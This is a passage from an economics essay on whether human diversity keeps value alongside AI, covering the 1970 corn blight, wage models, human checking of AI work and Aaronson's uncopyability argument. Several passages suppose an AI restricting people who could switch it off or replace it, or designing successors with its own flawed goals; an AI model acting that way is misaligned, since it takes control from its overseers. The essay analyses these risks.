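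The corn crop hadn't looked uniform. In the spring of 1970, the plant scientist Art Hooker noted that the hybrids varied because seed companies used many different inbred lines, according to AgWeb's *When the Corn Died*. *Hybrid Seeds in History and Historiography* recounts the activist Pat Mooney's later argument that the many brand names had hidden the sameness from farmers. In a Wisconsin field test described by the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2025), Deane Arny and a colleague isolated the effect of the cytoplasm by planting inbred lines that were otherwise identical. Lines with Texas cytoplasm were susceptible and those without it were resistant. A buyer who counts AI brands could make the same mistake as the farmers, because many companies' models may start from the same open weights.

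Breeders still had lines with normal cytoplasm, which served as the reserve. According to the plant pathologist Jerald Pataky, the replacement was in place within two years, after one cycle of seed production, and the average yield was 10% higher than ever before. But workers had to remove tassels by hand again, and the substitute hybrids performed less well, according to North Dakota State University's *Maternal Inheritance and Maternal Effects*. The recovery also owed a lot to luck. Farmers planted more resistant seed than expected in 1971, but Bauer considers that year's cool, dry summer the main reason the blight was milder.

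The 1970 corn case supports keeping a reserve, but gives less support to keeping people as the reserve. The resistant lines saved later crops, not that year's, so the 40 in the hospital example should include only losses that occur after the doctors take over. The resistant lines were also ordinary corn without one faulty component, rather than a distant crop such as wheat. The closest equivalent would be a second AI system built without the flaw.

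Corn also multiplies much faster than expertise. One plant can yield several hundred seeds, so a small stock can supply a country within a few seasons. If 1,000 experts each train two others every five years, and the new experts do the same, there will be 81,000 experts after 20 years, and it will take 25 years to pass 100,000. A reserve of people therefore has to be large enough for the emergency from the start, unless AI systems can speed up the teaching. But AI teachers would be risky if they had the flaw that the experts were supposed to correct.

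### When many others can do the same job

Conservationists have long argued that any species might contain a cure for some disease. David Simpson, Roger Sedjo and John Reid tested this argument in 1996 and found that it gives drug companies very little reason to save one more species. That species probably has no cure if cures are rare in nature, and if they are common, another species probably has one too.

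Suppose a cure is worth $100 million, each species has the same independent chance of containing it, and testing is free. An extra species then adds value only if it contains the cure and none of the others do.

| Other species available | Value of one more, if the chance is 1 in 1,000 | Value of one more, if the chance is 1 in 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100,000 | $100 |
| 1,000 | about $36,800 | about $100 |
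| 10,000 | about $4.50 | about $99 |

When 10,000 other species are available, one more is worth at most about $3,700, whatever the chance of success. Simpson, Sedjo and Reid's own upper estimates, based on assumptions meant to be generous, were about $9,400 for a species and about $20 for a hectare of western Ecuador, the most valuable place they considered.

Gordon Rausser and Arthur Small replied in 2000 that companies don't test species at random. Ecologists can often say which species are most promising, and those leads are valuable because they shorten the search. Rausser and Small estimated that land in western Ecuador was worth about $9,000 a hectare for drug research. In 2006 Christopher Costello and Michael Ward traced most of the difference between the two teams' estimates to the numbers they had assumed, not to the order of the search, and concluded that drug research gives companies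 little reason to conserve land.

The original argument is a serious objection when applied to people. If AI systems can supply 10,000 varied approaches to a problem, one person's approach is the 10,001st, worth about $4.50 on the numbers above.

The calculation changes if the AI systems can fail together. Suppose there is a one in ten chance that all 10,000 approaches share a flaw that makes them useless for this problem. One person with an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of solving it is then worth about $10,000, nearly all of it from the one case in ten where nobody else can help. But each additional person adds less, because someone else may already have solved the problem. If 10,000 people with the same independent chance were already available, one more would be worth only about 45 cents, plus the little she adds when the AI systems work. A good case for keeping several thousand human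 experts therefore does not justify keeping several million.

Rausser and Small's point applies to people too. A person is worth far more as a reserve if others know in advance that she has experience the AI systems lack, such as thirty years of treating a disease that the medical literature barely covers. A register of who knows what might cost little compared with keeping everyone in practice.

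### Practice, records and institutions

Libraries of manuals are the cheapest way to keep knowledge in reserve, but they omit whatever their writers didn't think to include. American weapons engineers found this out when they tried to make more Fogbank, a secret material used in old nuclear warheads. The original plant had closed, few records remained and most of the staff had gone. The engineers eventually discovered that the old process had depended on an impurity that the original workers hadn't known was important. The problem delayed work on one type of warhead by about a year and added nearly $70 million to its cost.

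Practice preserves more, but only if people keep doing the work. Craftsmen rebuild the main buildings of Japan's Ise shrine every twenty years, so each generation learns the carpentry from the last by doing it. Institutions such as medical schools, licensing boards and guilds make this kind of teaching possible by deciding who learns, who teaches and whose work is good enough.

Both cases suggest that losses of skill are often difficult to reverse but not permanent. Engineers made Fogbank again, and the shrine's builders resumed after wars had interrupted the custom for more than a century. Skills also disappear gradually. If a country stopped training radiologists today, its youngest would retire in about 35 years. It could resume training before then, though it would have fewer and older teachers each year. This weakens the claim that people must decide now. The option value of keeping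 a skill is greatest when restoring it would take longer than an emergency would allow.

Johar argues that schools and employers that judge people by what they can measure and compare with machines will gradually produce people who are good at what is measured. Other ways of thinking and cooperating may then become difficult or impossible to recover. A reader's comment on the essay gives Rory Sutherland's example of a hotel that replaces its doorman with an automatic door, then finds out too late that he also kept the place secure, hailed taxis and recognised regular guests. An inventory of human skills would probably leave out functions like these.

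The argument gives a good reason to be cautious about dismissing people based on a short list of tasks. It can't show how much caution is justified, because not every possible human future can be worth preserving regardless of the resources required. Even a rough estimate, such as whether the chance of needing a skill is above or below one in fifteen, would help more than the observation that the future is unknown.

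Some writers on AI safety apply the same reasoning to AI itself. They argue that any advanced AI system unsure of its later needs should keep many possible futures open, and that it has a practical reason to let people live freely because they are a good source of new possibilities. One proponent concedes that this reason would protect people only as long as they created more possibilities than they destroyed, and that nobody knows how to measure possibilities.

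A more basic difficulty is that an option is valuable to whoever holds it, and people can close off an AI system's options, for example by switching it off or building a rival. A system trying to keep its own options open might therefore restrict people. It might also decide that a library, a seed bank and a few thousand people would preserve most of what it could ever need.

### Whether designed minds would be a better reserve

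If Anyone Builds It regards such arguments as wishful thinking. It argues that people begin with an outcome they like, a world in which AI preserves humanity, and then look for reasons why an AI would want it. The book suggests starting from what the AI wants and looking for the most efficient way to get it. For almost any goal, the most efficient way would not involve a population of happy, healthy, free people. Even if a superintelligence needed diverse advice, it could design minds that are more varied than people and need less energy.

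The first part of this claim is plausible. Human brains are variations on one design, while a designer could vary a mind's memory, senses, speed and way of learning. The claim about energy is less obvious today. The average person accounts for about 2,400 watts of the world's energy use, including heating, transport and industry, which is comparable to the power used by one or two leading AI chips. But the chips can run all week, while a person works perhaps 40 hours, and chips are still improving. A designed mind also costs very little to keep in reserve, since a stored file needs no salary or practice.

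In the hospital example, designed minds reduce the value of keeping doctors. If these minds would miss a share s of the cases in which the main AI systems fail, the doctors are worth 0.1 × s × 30 − 2, which is positive only if s is above two thirds. People would then be worth keeping only if most attempts to build an alternative had the same flaw as the main systems. But if keeping the doctors practicing cost 0.5 instead of 2, s would only need to be above one sixth.

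The reply overlooks an advantage people have in upkeep. A superintelligence deciding whether to keep humanity would count the whole cost of feeding and housing everyone, but a human society will feed and house its members anyway, so the reserve adds only the cost of keeping them in practice. That cost is close to zero for skills people practise for pleasure, such as gardening, sailing and chess. At that cost, the reserve is worth having even if it is very unlikely to be needed, as long as it could do something useful.

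There are also reasons to think s might be high. Designers can deliberately vary only the features they have thought of, and corn breeders had varied nearly everything except the component that failed. A designer could instead vary minds at random, but most of the results would be useless, and it would be hard to know which odd ones to keep. People differ in ways that no AI designer chose, and their ancestors survived plagues, famines and wars. That is evidence of resilience to similar disasters, but much weaker evidence that people would notice an error in a system that manages a continent's electricity.

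The argument for keeping people is strongest if the AI systems share a flaw in their goals rather than their knowledge. An AI system with the wrong goals can't be trusted to design its own replacements, since it may give them the same goals or make them easy to control. People could build the alternatives themselves, but only if enough of them still understood the work. A human reserve would then be useful because its members don't answer to the AI, even if they know less. However, the 40 that the reserve saves in the example assumes that people could take over. The reserve might save nothing against a far more capable system determined to stop it. The argument also gives the AI system itself no reason to keep people.

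People may also want human diversity for its own sake. In *On the Intrinsic Value of Diversity*, Baum and Owe (2022) use thought experiments to conclude that many kinds of diversity have intrinsic value, but that this value may be weak compared with others. Valuing diversity for its own sake also gives little reason to keep human diversity in particular, because a wide range of designed minds would supply more diversity.

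Baum and Owe discuss a case from the philosopher Neil Levy in which a machine painlessly turns willing members of a minority culture into members of the majority. The converts may be better off, and the world still has many cultures, yet most people feel that something bad has happened. Levy infers that people care about the particular culture as well as about diversity. In Weitzman's ranking, this attachment belongs in U, the direct value placed on each item, so making machines more varied would not change it. But U depends on who is doing the ranking, and an AI system might set it at zero.

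## What human differences would earn in wages

A reserve of varied people can be worth keeping even if no employer pays anyone for being in it. How much a person's difference adds to their wages depends mainly on what else an employer could rent to do the same job.

In the small economy that Imas and colleagues describe, coders have a skill of 9 in coding and 1 in writing, and writers have the reverse. A balanced team of the two has a competence of 5, against 1.8 for a team of either type alone. Output per worker is the firm's competence multiplied by a factor that depends on its size. The factor rises at first, as members divide up the work, then falls as they spend more time keeping each other informed. For coders and writers it peaks at about 2.76, in firms of six, so a balanced team makes 13.8 units per worker. Each unit sells for 0.3 and competition leaves firms no profit, so each worker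 earns 4.13. Before the writers came, coders made 5.0 units each and earned 1.49.

People who stay out of these firms get 0.25, so nearly all of the 4.13 is scarcity rent. There are only six coders, and firms would hire more at lower pay if they could.

Suppose a developer releases a general AI that scores 3 at both skills, between a lone worker and the balanced team, and works with others as well as a coder does. A copy costs 1 to run and makes 3 × 2.76 = 8.3 units, so a unit costs 0.121. If the market is large, firms will run more copies until the price falls from 0.30 to that cost. Each worker on the human team still makes 13.8 units, but now earns only 1.67 from them. The team's members are 5/3 times as competent as a copy, so they earn 5/3 of what a copy costs.

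If the AI improves to 6 at both skills, it also beats the team, and pay falls to 5/6, or about 0.83. People still work, because that is more than 0.25. On these assumptions, they would stop only when the AI's skills passed 20 and pay fell below 0.25.

Workers paid 0.83 can still buy 13.8 units of what the firms make, as they could when paid 4.13, because the price fell in proportion to their pay. They can buy much less of anything whose price has not fallen.

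General AI also reduces what coders gain from writers. Without AI, the writers' arrival raised a coder's pay by 2.64. With AI, a coder who has no writers to work with can join five copies of the AI that scores 3. That team averages 4 at coding and 2.67 at writing, for a competence of 3.2, and brings in 6.4. The copies cost 5, which leaves the coder 1.40. Writers would raise the coder's pay to 1.67, a gain of only 0.27, because the copies already supply most of the writing that a coder lacks.

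In a more general version of the model, Imas and colleagues show that what a firm will pay for a worker equals the cost of an AI copy, plus or minus the value of each difference between the worker and the copy. In their example, a copy costs 1 and scores 3 in both coding and writing, and in a large firm of copies each point of either skill is worth 1/6. A coder who is 6 points better than a copy at coding and 2 points worse at writing is worth 1 + 6/6 − 2/6 = 1.67. Someone who scores 4 in coding and 1 in writing also differs from the AI, but is worth only 1 + 1/6 − 2/6 = 0.83, less than a copy. Firms pay workers for being better than AI at something the firm needs, not simply for being different.

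### Copies and specialised AI

Copies of one model can't make up for each other's weaknesses the way coders and writers can. If every copy scores 3 at both coding and writing, the team's average is 3 in each, whether it has six members or six thousand.

Specialised AI models could form one. Imas and colleagues allow for this when they define what a team can do, but their results on pay assume a single type of machine. The table extends their example to other types of machine, each costing 1 per copy and coordinating as well as a coder or writer does. It assumes firms of six and a large market.

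| AI that firms can rent | Price of a unit | Coder's pay | Writer's pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | 4.13 | 4.13 |
| General AI that scores 3 and 3 | 0.12 | 1.67 | 1.67 |
| General AI that scores 6 and 6 | 0.06 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Coding AI that scores 9 and 1 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 6.93 |
| Both the coding AI and a writing AI that scores 1 and 9 | 0.07 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The coding AI drives down coders' wages and raises writers'. One writer working with five copies of it forms a team with a competence of 3.58 that brings in 11.93, of which the writer keeps 6.93 after paying for the copies. The writer's gain lasts only until someone builds a writing AI. The two models together then have the same mix of skills as the people, and since firms can copy both, neither coders nor writers earn more than a copy costs.

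So wages for human variety depend on whether AI developers leave some skills uncovered. People specialise because learning a skill takes years, but that limit doesn't stop a model that codes well from also writing well. A single AI that scored 9 at both skills would outperform any team in the table. If developers do face a trade-off between skills, they can cheaply fine-tune a general model for each job. A skill might stay uncovered because its market is too small to repay even the cost of fine-tuning, or because nobody has recorded the examples an AI would learn from.

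### When AI coordinates better than people

The economy also has two coordinators, who score only 1 at both skills but help colleagues work together. Their score for coordination is 0.97, against 0.75 for coders and writers. The best size for a firm is

1.75 / (1 − c) − 1

where c is its members' average score for coordination. A score of 0.75 gives firms of six, 0.95 gives 34 and 0.99 gives 174. Above 1, a firm grows more productive with every member it adds, so a single giant firm can undercut all others in a large market.

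Imas and colleagues calculate pay for four kinds of general AI. "Average" skills means a score of 1.69, the average for people in this economy working alone. "Very good" coordination means a value above 1.

| AI's skills | AI's coordination | Specialist's pay | Coordinator's pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | No AI | 4.15 | 2.41 |
| Average | Average | 2.90 | 1.30 |
| 12 | Average | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Average | Very good | 0.41 | 0.25 |
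| 12 | Very good | 0.27 | 0.25 |

When AI is very skilled but coordinates poorly, coordinators earn more than specialists because they raise the output of extremely productive copies, but this advantage disappears when AI coordinates very well. In the fourth row, firms employ only about one of the two coordinators, and both get 0.25. In this model, workers of one kind earn a scarcity rent only if firms want to hire all of them. Specialists keep their jobs in a smaller market where buyers don't want enough output to support a giant firm.

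AI can also displace a team of human specialists without matching its competence. In another of the economists' examples, people could earn 1 elsewhere, AI scores 4 at both skills, and the balanced human team has a competence of 5. When the AI's coordination is 0.80, all twelve specialists have jobs and earn 1.14. At about 0.85, firms of eleven AI copies become cheaper than the human teams, and the number of specialists with jobs falls from twelve to zero, with little warning from their wages beforehand.

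Current AI seems far from that point. Imas and colleagues cite Toby Ord's estimate that a group's output grows with the number of AI agents raised to a power between 0.48 and 0.68, so ten times as many agents would produce only three to five times as much. They point out that the estimate probably understates the value of such groups, since it doesn't count how much sooner a group finishes.

### Comparative advantage and the price of computing

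Comparative advantage can keep people in work even when AI is better at every task. Suppose a computer can produce 100 translations or 10 contracts in an hour, while a person can produce one translation or one contract. If the person drafts a contract, she frees a tenth of a computer-hour, enough for ten translations. If she translates, she frees only a hundredth of a computer-hour, enough for one translation, so everyone gains if she drafts contracts.

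A worker's pay can't exceed the value of the computing her work saves. Suppose she finishes one contract an hour, and an AI system would need a tenth of a computer-hour to do the same contract. If a computer-hour costs $200, she can earn up to $20 an hour. If the price falls to $20, she can earn at most $2. Comparative advantage means people still have useful work to do, but that work may not pay enough to live on.

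Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, applies this reasoning to a whole economy. He assumes that AI can eventually do every kind of work with a finite amount of computing power, and that the supply of computing power grows without limit. In his model, the economy can't keep growing without *bottleneck* work, such as energy and logistics, but it can keep growing with a fixed amount of *supplementary* work, such as design and hospitality.

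Restrepo explains that AI eventually does some of every kind of bottleneck work, so any work left entirely to people is supplementary. If people alone did part of the bottleneck work, their part would stay the same size while AI's part kept growing, and the human part would hold everything back. It would then be worth putting computing power into the human part too.

Wages then approach the cost of the computing needed to reproduce a person's work. If an hour of someone's work would take 50 units of computing, and a unit is worth $1, the person earns $50 an hour. People with several skills earn the most by using the one that would take the most computing to replace. Supplementary work that isn't automated pays less than the computing to replace it would cost, since otherwise it would be worth automating.

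Suppose 100 million people each do work that would take 50 units an hour. Together they are equivalent to 5 billion units.

| Computing power (billion units) | Output per hour | Total wages per hour | Labour's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | $10 billion | $5 billion | 50% |
| 45 | $50 billion | $5 billion | 10% |
| 495 | $500 billion | $5 billion | 1% |

The average wage stays at $50 throughout, but labour's share of income approaches zero. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs at most 10¹⁸ operations per second and that the economy's computers could one day perform 10⁵⁴. Eight billion brains would then supply less than one part in 10²⁶ of the total computing power.

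Restrepo also proves that total wages can't fall below their level before AI. If they did, a group of people could withdraw, produce things in the old way, and earn as much as before. The coders and writers are an example, since their shrinking pay always buys 13.8 units of their own product. But the proof covers only the total, so some people can lose a great deal while others gain. It also fails if the people who withdraw need land or energy that AI firms have made expensive.

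During the transition, people with rare skills can still earn a lot by doing bottleneck work that AI can't yet do, and this scarcity rent may grow as the rest of the economy expands. If computing power limits automation, their pay gradually approaches the cost of computing. If the limit is that nobody yet knows how to build the AI, their pay drops suddenly when somebody works it out.

In this economy people differ in skill, and some earn more than others as a result. But once AI does all the bottleneck work, what a person adds no longer depends on who else is working. If all work is bottleneck work, total output is

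output = A × (computing power + Σ computing that each person saves)

where A is the value of a unit of computing power. Ten people with ten different skills add exactly as much as ten people with the same skill, provided the work of each would take equally much computing to reproduce. Nobody gets a bonus for filling a colleague's gaps, because AI already fills them.

The result depends on the assumption that enough computing can reproduce any work. Restrepo applies it even to the "human touch" of a therapist, arguing that a superb AI system could make up for any lack of it by doing more. Independent judgement is a harder case, because running a model for longer won't remove a mistake that all its copies share. An employer would need a second model without that mistake, and the cost of building one would limit what a human adviser could charge. If nobody could build one, Restrepo's limit would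 not apply to the adviser.

Pay also has no such limit for some people if AI continues to depend on their work. In *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026), wages rise faster than the economy grows for workers who both help build AI and work alongside it, while wages fall for workers whom AI can replace. The ratio between the two wages depends on how productive AI is, not on how many workers of each kind there are, so being rare doesn't raise the first group's pay relative to the second's. The first group's gains would presumably end if AI could build its successors without them.

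### AI with uneven knowledge

*The Turing Valley* (Ide and Talamàs, 2026) models wages when AI knows more than people in one field and less in another. Either an AI tries a problem and asks a person when it gets stuck, or a person tries first and asks an AI. Firms choose whichever arrangement pays people more, because machines are plentiful and human time is scarce.

In a simple example, every problem has a technical part and a local part, each with a difficulty drawn at random between 0 and 1. Someone who scores 0.8 on local knowledge can handle 80% of the local parts. People score 0.2 on technical and 0.8 on local knowledge, and the AI scores 0.9 and 0.4. Solving a problem alone requires handling both parts, so a person solves 0.2 × 0.8 = 16% of problems and the AI solves 0.9 × 0.4 = 36%. Each solved problem earns 1, and helping takes half as long as trying a problem.

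If the two can combine partial answers, the AI does the technical part and the person does the local part, and together they solve 0.9 × 0.8 = 72% of problems. The AI asks for help on the 64% of problems it can't solve alone, so one person has time to support 1 / (0.5 × 0.64) = 3.125 machines. Each machine's success rate rises by 36 percentage points, so the person contributes 3.125 × 0.36 = 1.13, and competition between firms sets her wage at that amount.

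If the person and the machine can exchange only complete answers, they solve only the 44% of problems that at least one of them could have solved alone. It is then better for the person to try first. She gets stuck on 84% of problems, and her questions take up 0.42 of a machine's time for each problem she tries. A machine rents for 0.36, the value of what it could solve alone, so this help costs 0.15 and leaves her 0.29.

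| AI's technical and local knowledge | Pay if only complete answers help | Pay if partial answers combine |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.4 | 0.29 | 1.13 |
| 1.0 and 0.4 | 0.31 | 1.33 |
| 0.9 and 0.6 | 0.35 | 0.78 |
| 1.0 and 1.0 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| 1.0 and 0 | 0.32 | 1.60 |

Pay rises in both columns when the AI improves where it is already strong. When it improves where it is weak, pay rises if only complete answers help and falls if partial answers combine. If only complete answers help, workers do best with an AI that is perfect at everything. If partial answers combine, they do best with an AI that has all the technical knowledge and none of the local knowledge. The 0.58 in the fourth row is the machine time a person saves by trying a problem first, so the result with perfect AI resembles Restrepo's.

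It is unclear which column is closer to real work. Ide and Talamàs note that experiments on human–AI teams measure whether a team does better than people or AI alone, but don't separate the two kinds of help. The medical study by Zöller and colleagues pooled finished diagnoses, which allows only complete answers. A lawyer and an AI drafting a contract together are more likely to combine partial ones.

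All people in this model are identical, and so are all machines, so any premium comes from how people differ from AI, not from one another. The premium is also fragile for the same reason as the writer's 6.93. If developers built a second AI with a score of 0.8 on local knowledge, it could help instead of a person, and the person's pay would fall towards the rent of that machine.

### Pay for checking AI's work

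In these three models, buyers can tell good output from bad. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu argue that telling them apart becomes the main difficulty once AI makes the work cheap. They compare the cost of automating a task with the cost of having a person check the result. They think people adopted AI first for things like pictures and short pieces of code because a person can judge these in seconds. A week-long project by an AI agent is cheap to produce but may be very expensive to check.

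The economists expect pay for any measurable task to fall towards the cost of computing, however much training the task used to require. People would earn more by deciding what AI should do, checking its work and accepting liability when it is wrong. The economists reply to Restrepo that people would be missed, because a growing quantity of unchecked output can look like wealth while being worth much less. The two sides disagree about whether AI can do the checking. If it can, the cost of computing will set the pay for checking too.

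Catalini, Hui and Wu doubt that it can do so safely, because an AI checking another AI is likely to share its blind spots. Kim and colleagues found that a model marking other models' answers accepted mistakes it would have made itself.

The more an AI checker shares the blind spots of the AI it checks, the more a human checker can charge. Suppose an AI writes safety reports, and 2% of them contain a hidden error that costs $3,000, for an expected loss of $60 a report. An AI checker costs $1, and a human checker catches every error. If the AI checker catches 90% of errors, the remaining expected loss is $6, so a firm that bears the whole loss will pay a person up to $7 to do the checking instead. If the AI checker shares the writer's blind spots and catches only 30%, the remaining loss is $42, and the firm will pay up to $43. A firm that believes the AI checker catches 90% when it catches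 30% will offer at most $7 for a service worth $43.

Differences among the checkers matter much less. If each person catches 80% of the errors instead of all of them, one person leaves an expected loss of $12. A second person who misses the same errors adds nothing, but one who errs independently reduces the expected loss by another $9.60. If a person's time costs $40 a report, nobody will hire the second until the stakes are more than four times as high. Independent second opinions from people could therefore earn money on bridges and new drugs, but probably not on routine reports.

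### When variety raises output but not pay

The four models make different assumptions about variety.

| Model | Kinds of AI | Kinds of people | What variety among people does to pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imas and colleagues | One, which firms can copy without limit | Many | Raises it, but by less as general AI improves |
| Restrepo | In effect, one for each task | Many | Lets some earn more than others, up to the cost of computing |
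| Ide and Talamàs | One, with uneven knowledge | One | Not considered, though differing from AI can raise pay |
| *Some Simple Economics of AGI* | Many agents that may share blind spots | Experts and others, all with limited time | Secondary to whether people can check AI's work |

People would earn the most for their differences if AI came in only one type, and they would earn no lasting premium for them if there were an AI for every task. The claim that people will earn wages for their diversity therefore depends on AI systems staying alike.

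The claim that diversity is useful holds up better, because pay can fall without output falling. The twelve coders and writers make 165 units in balanced teams, compared with 60 in separate ones. General AI doesn't change this gain of 105 units, but it lowers the gain's value from 32 at the original price to 13 when AI scores 3 at both skills, and to 6 when AI scores 6.

Some useful services earn nothing because the people who benefit aren't the ones who would have to pay. Suppose each safety report is worth $50 to a firm, an AI writes it for $1, and the only available check is a person who costs $40 and catches every error. An error causes a $3,000 loss, but the firm pays only $500 of it and its customers bear the rest.

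| | Firm's profit per report | Benefit to everyone per report |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 50 − 1 − 10 = $39 | 50 − 1 − 60 = −$11 |
| Human check | 50 − 1 − 40 = $9 | 50 − 1 − 40 = $9 |

Checking raises the total by $20 a report but cuts the firm's profit by $30, so the firm hires no checker. If the law made the firm pay the full $3,000, its profit without a check would be −$11, and it would hire one. Catalini, Hui and Wu recommend liability rules for this reason.

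Liability helps less when one discovery benefits everyone. Suppose a thousand banks use AI systems with the same undiscovered flaw, which will cost each of them $1 million. An unusual analyst could find it with $5 million of work. The discovery is worth $1 billion in total, but no bank would pay more than the $1 million it would save, and each would rather wait for another to pay, since the news will spread. A regulator could charge every bank $5,000 and hire the analyst. Weisbrod makes the same kind of argument for subsidising hospitals that healthy people rarely use. Catalini, Hui and Wu propose that governments treat the means of checking AI as a public good.

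The regulator would have to know whom to hire. If one analyst in a thousand would notice the flaw, and nobody can tell which one, paying them all would cost $5 billion to prevent a $1 billion loss. Offering a prize to whoever finds the flaw would avoid having to identify that analyst in advance. But if a thousand analysts competed for a $100 million prize, each could expect an average of $100,000 for $5 million worth of work, so few would enter.

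A difference that many people share may also earn no extra pay, however useful it is. If ten thousand retired nurses could each spot a kind of error that every AI system misses, and hospitals need only a hundred of them, a nurse who asks for more than the others will lose the job to one of the 9,900 who were not hired. The hospitals might gain millions from the nurses' experience while paying them only enough to bring a hundred of them back to work.

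## The value of being impossible to copy

People's wages, and their worth as a reserve, depend on what they can do that machines can't. In *The Problem of Human Specialness in the Age of AI* (2024), the theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson gives a reason to value people regardless of ability. Each person exists only once, while anyone with an AI system's files can copy it, rewind it and run it again.

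Aaronson, who was working on AI safety at OpenAI when he gave the talk, noticed that he never wanted to frame an AI-generated picture. However good it was, he could refresh the page and get a thousand others that were as good on average. He thinks this is because the AI never "commits" to anything. If someone picks one of the thousand and hangs it up, that person has made the real decision and the AI has given technical help. A novelist does commit, because she can write only so many books and can't go back to being thirty to write a different one.

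For the same reason, he doubts that people would follow an AI genius. An AI trained on the Beatles' records might write 5,000 more songs like "Yesterday". But the Beatles also changed what listeners wanted, so people now judge songs partly by standards the band set. An AI might propose a new standard too, but listeners could see a thousand others it might equally have proposed, and would have little reason to choose that one.

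Aaronson admits that this is unfair to AI, whose work might pass for genius if everyone agreed to ignore the alternatives. His claim is partly a prediction about how people will feel, so experiments with buyers can test it.

### What physics forbids

The argument would weaken if engineers could copy people. Whether they could depends, according to Aaronson, on what makes someone who they are. If it is only the pattern of neurons and their connections, a good enough scan would capture it, and a computer could run any number of copies. If it also includes details at the level of molecules, a result in quantum mechanics called the *no-cloning theorem* would rule out an exact copy.

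Under the no-cloning theorem, no device can perfectly copy an unknown quantum state. For example, a photon, a particle of light, has an angle of polarisation. A filter can test the angle, but the photon either gets through or doesn't, and that is the only result. A photon at 45° gets through a vertical filter half the time, and if it does, it comes out vertical, so the original angle is lost. A copier that didn't measure the photon would also fail. If it copied vertical and horizontal photons correctly, it would turn a 45° photon into a linked pair. Each photon in the pair would pass a 45° filter only half the time, whereas a true copy would always pass.

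The theorem covers only unknown states, so anyone who knows a photon's angle can make as many photons like it as they want. It also allows imperfect copies. The best possible general-purpose copier can turn one photon into two that each pass a test for the original angle five times out of six.

*The No-Cloning Theorem and the Human Condition* (Aaronson 2016), an after-dinner talk to quantum cryptographers, contrasts unknown quantum states with the information in a fax, which anyone can copy. Physicists can move such a state from one place to another by quantum teleportation, but this destroys the original. If a person's identity depended on such states, she could in principle travel to Mars this way, but nobody could make a copy of her.

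Much of this is speculative, and Aaronson said in the same talk that he didn't know whether it was true. He suggests that particles in unknown states, which have been flying around since shortly after the Big Bang, enter people's heads, affect the channels that control whether neurons fire, and sometimes change a decision. An observer couldn't put reliable odds on that decision without measuring the particles, which would disturb them. He doesn't claim that the brain is a quantum computer. No experiment has shown that a human choice depended on such a particle, and the effects might be just noise.

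Even if Aaronson is right, the theorem protects a person's identity much better than her job. An employer who wants a lawyer's judgement needs only a copy that gives equally good advice, and a rough copy might do that. Aaronson accepts that a crude brain scan, or a model trained on someone's emails, could produce something intelligent, but he doubts that it would be the same person.

### Whether unpredictability is worth anything

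Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, objected in the comments on Aaronson's *My podcast with Dan Faggella* that unpredictability doesn't make someone's choices valuable. She said she chooses by working out which plan best serves her goals, so her choices have reasons and are largely predictable. She argued that someone who decided by drawing on arbitrary quantum information would hardly count as having a mind.

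Aaronson replied that there are often good reasons for more than one option, and that a choice between them need not be either fixed in advance or merely random. That leaves room for unpredictability but gives little reason to value it. If a doctor has two equally good job offers, nobody can predict which she will take, but this is also when her choice matters least. When one option is clearly better, people want her to choose it predictably.

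Kosoy also proposed a thought experiment in which an evil scientist replaces the unknown quantum states in a baby's brain with states that he has prepared and recorded. The baby, Alice, grows up normally, marries Bob and has children, but the scientist could in principle copy her. Kosoy asks whether Bob should stop loving Alice if he finds out, and whether Alice would become conscious only when an explosion destroyed the records.

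Aaronson replied by imagining a warehouse that holds a thousand identical copies of someone he loves. If the owners could shoot a few and print more, or erase the copies' memories of anything he had done to them, he would treat the copies quite differently from someone he believed to be irreplaceable. He agrees that quantum details have no moral importance in themselves, but they matter to him because they determine whether anyone can copy a person or restore them to an earlier state.

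Kosoy replied that what matters, then, is whether someone can make copies in practice. People already lose memories without losing their worth, and someone whose memory reset every ten years would lose much less than someone whose memory reset every ten seconds. Being able to rewind Alice also wouldn't give Bob the right to do it. Her point about practice is hard to answer, because nobody today can copy a brain, so people are irreplaceable whether or not the theorem applies to them.

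### An AI that runs only once

If uniqueness in practice counts, an AI could have it too. Aaronson considered a digital AI that takes some input from a random physical source, such as a lava lamp. He thought this wouldn't make the AI unique in any way that matters, because it would behave much the same without the lamp.

A commenter called Signer pointed out that a person stays the same person after losing a few neurons. Aaronson compared people to Stradivarius violins, which nobody can reproduce but which survive a scratch. Signer replied that if scratches don't matter, a copy accurate down to the level of scratches is good enough. This is a strong objection to the argument from physics. Aaronson himself supposes that violin makers can't reproduce a Stradivarius because they lack the knowledge, and somebody might acquire it.

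An AI with a private history has a stronger claim to being impossible to copy than one with a lava lamp. Suppose a company runs one assistant for one family for ten years, keeps its notes in a single place and makes no backup. If a fire destroyed the notes, the assistant would behave differently and nobody could restore it. But the family would have to trust the company not to have kept a copy, whereas people know that no company has a copy of a human relative. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, has suggested that until researchers know how to make powerful AI safe, it should run only on noisy analogue hardware, which would make copying difficult. People might accept that such an AI was unique.

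Some evidence suggests that buyers distrust the uniqueness of AI's work. The economist Alex Imas, in *What will be scarce?* (2026), describes an experiment with Graelin Mandel in which people bid for art prints. Being the only copy, instead of one of many, added 44% to the value of human-made prints but only 21% to the value of AI-generated ones. Imas doesn't say how many people bid.

Being unrepeatable doesn't make something good. A well-shuffled pack of cards is almost certainly in an order that has never occurred before, but nobody would pay extra for that order. A surgeon's fatal mistake also happens only once. One commenter noted that valuing whatever nobody can copy would mean protecting bacteria, and Aaronson replied that he values the combination of intelligence and uncopyability.

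His argument works better as a reason to protect people than as a reason to buy from them. He proposes training AI systems to respect and defer to intelligent beings that can't be backed up, since they get only one chance. He is unsure whether this would make AI safer, and says that being special won't protect humans from an AI that doesn't care about it.

### What buyers pay for

In experiments run between July and September 2026, buyers offered no more for work when they knew a person had designed it. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *Creative destruction*, had 296 people design simple computer games by sending three rounds of instructions to an AI coding agent. A language model also designed games, by sending the same agent a single instruction. The human designers then acted as buyers and stated the most they would pay, up to $1, to play another participant's game for at least a minute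 instead of the plain version it was based on. A random price then determined whether they bought it, so nobody could gain by understating that amount.

Customers offered an average of 47 cents for the AI's games and 37 cents for people's. The researchers then recruited 549 new customers and 180 professionals from creative industries to design games. The professionals' games also sold for less than the AI's.

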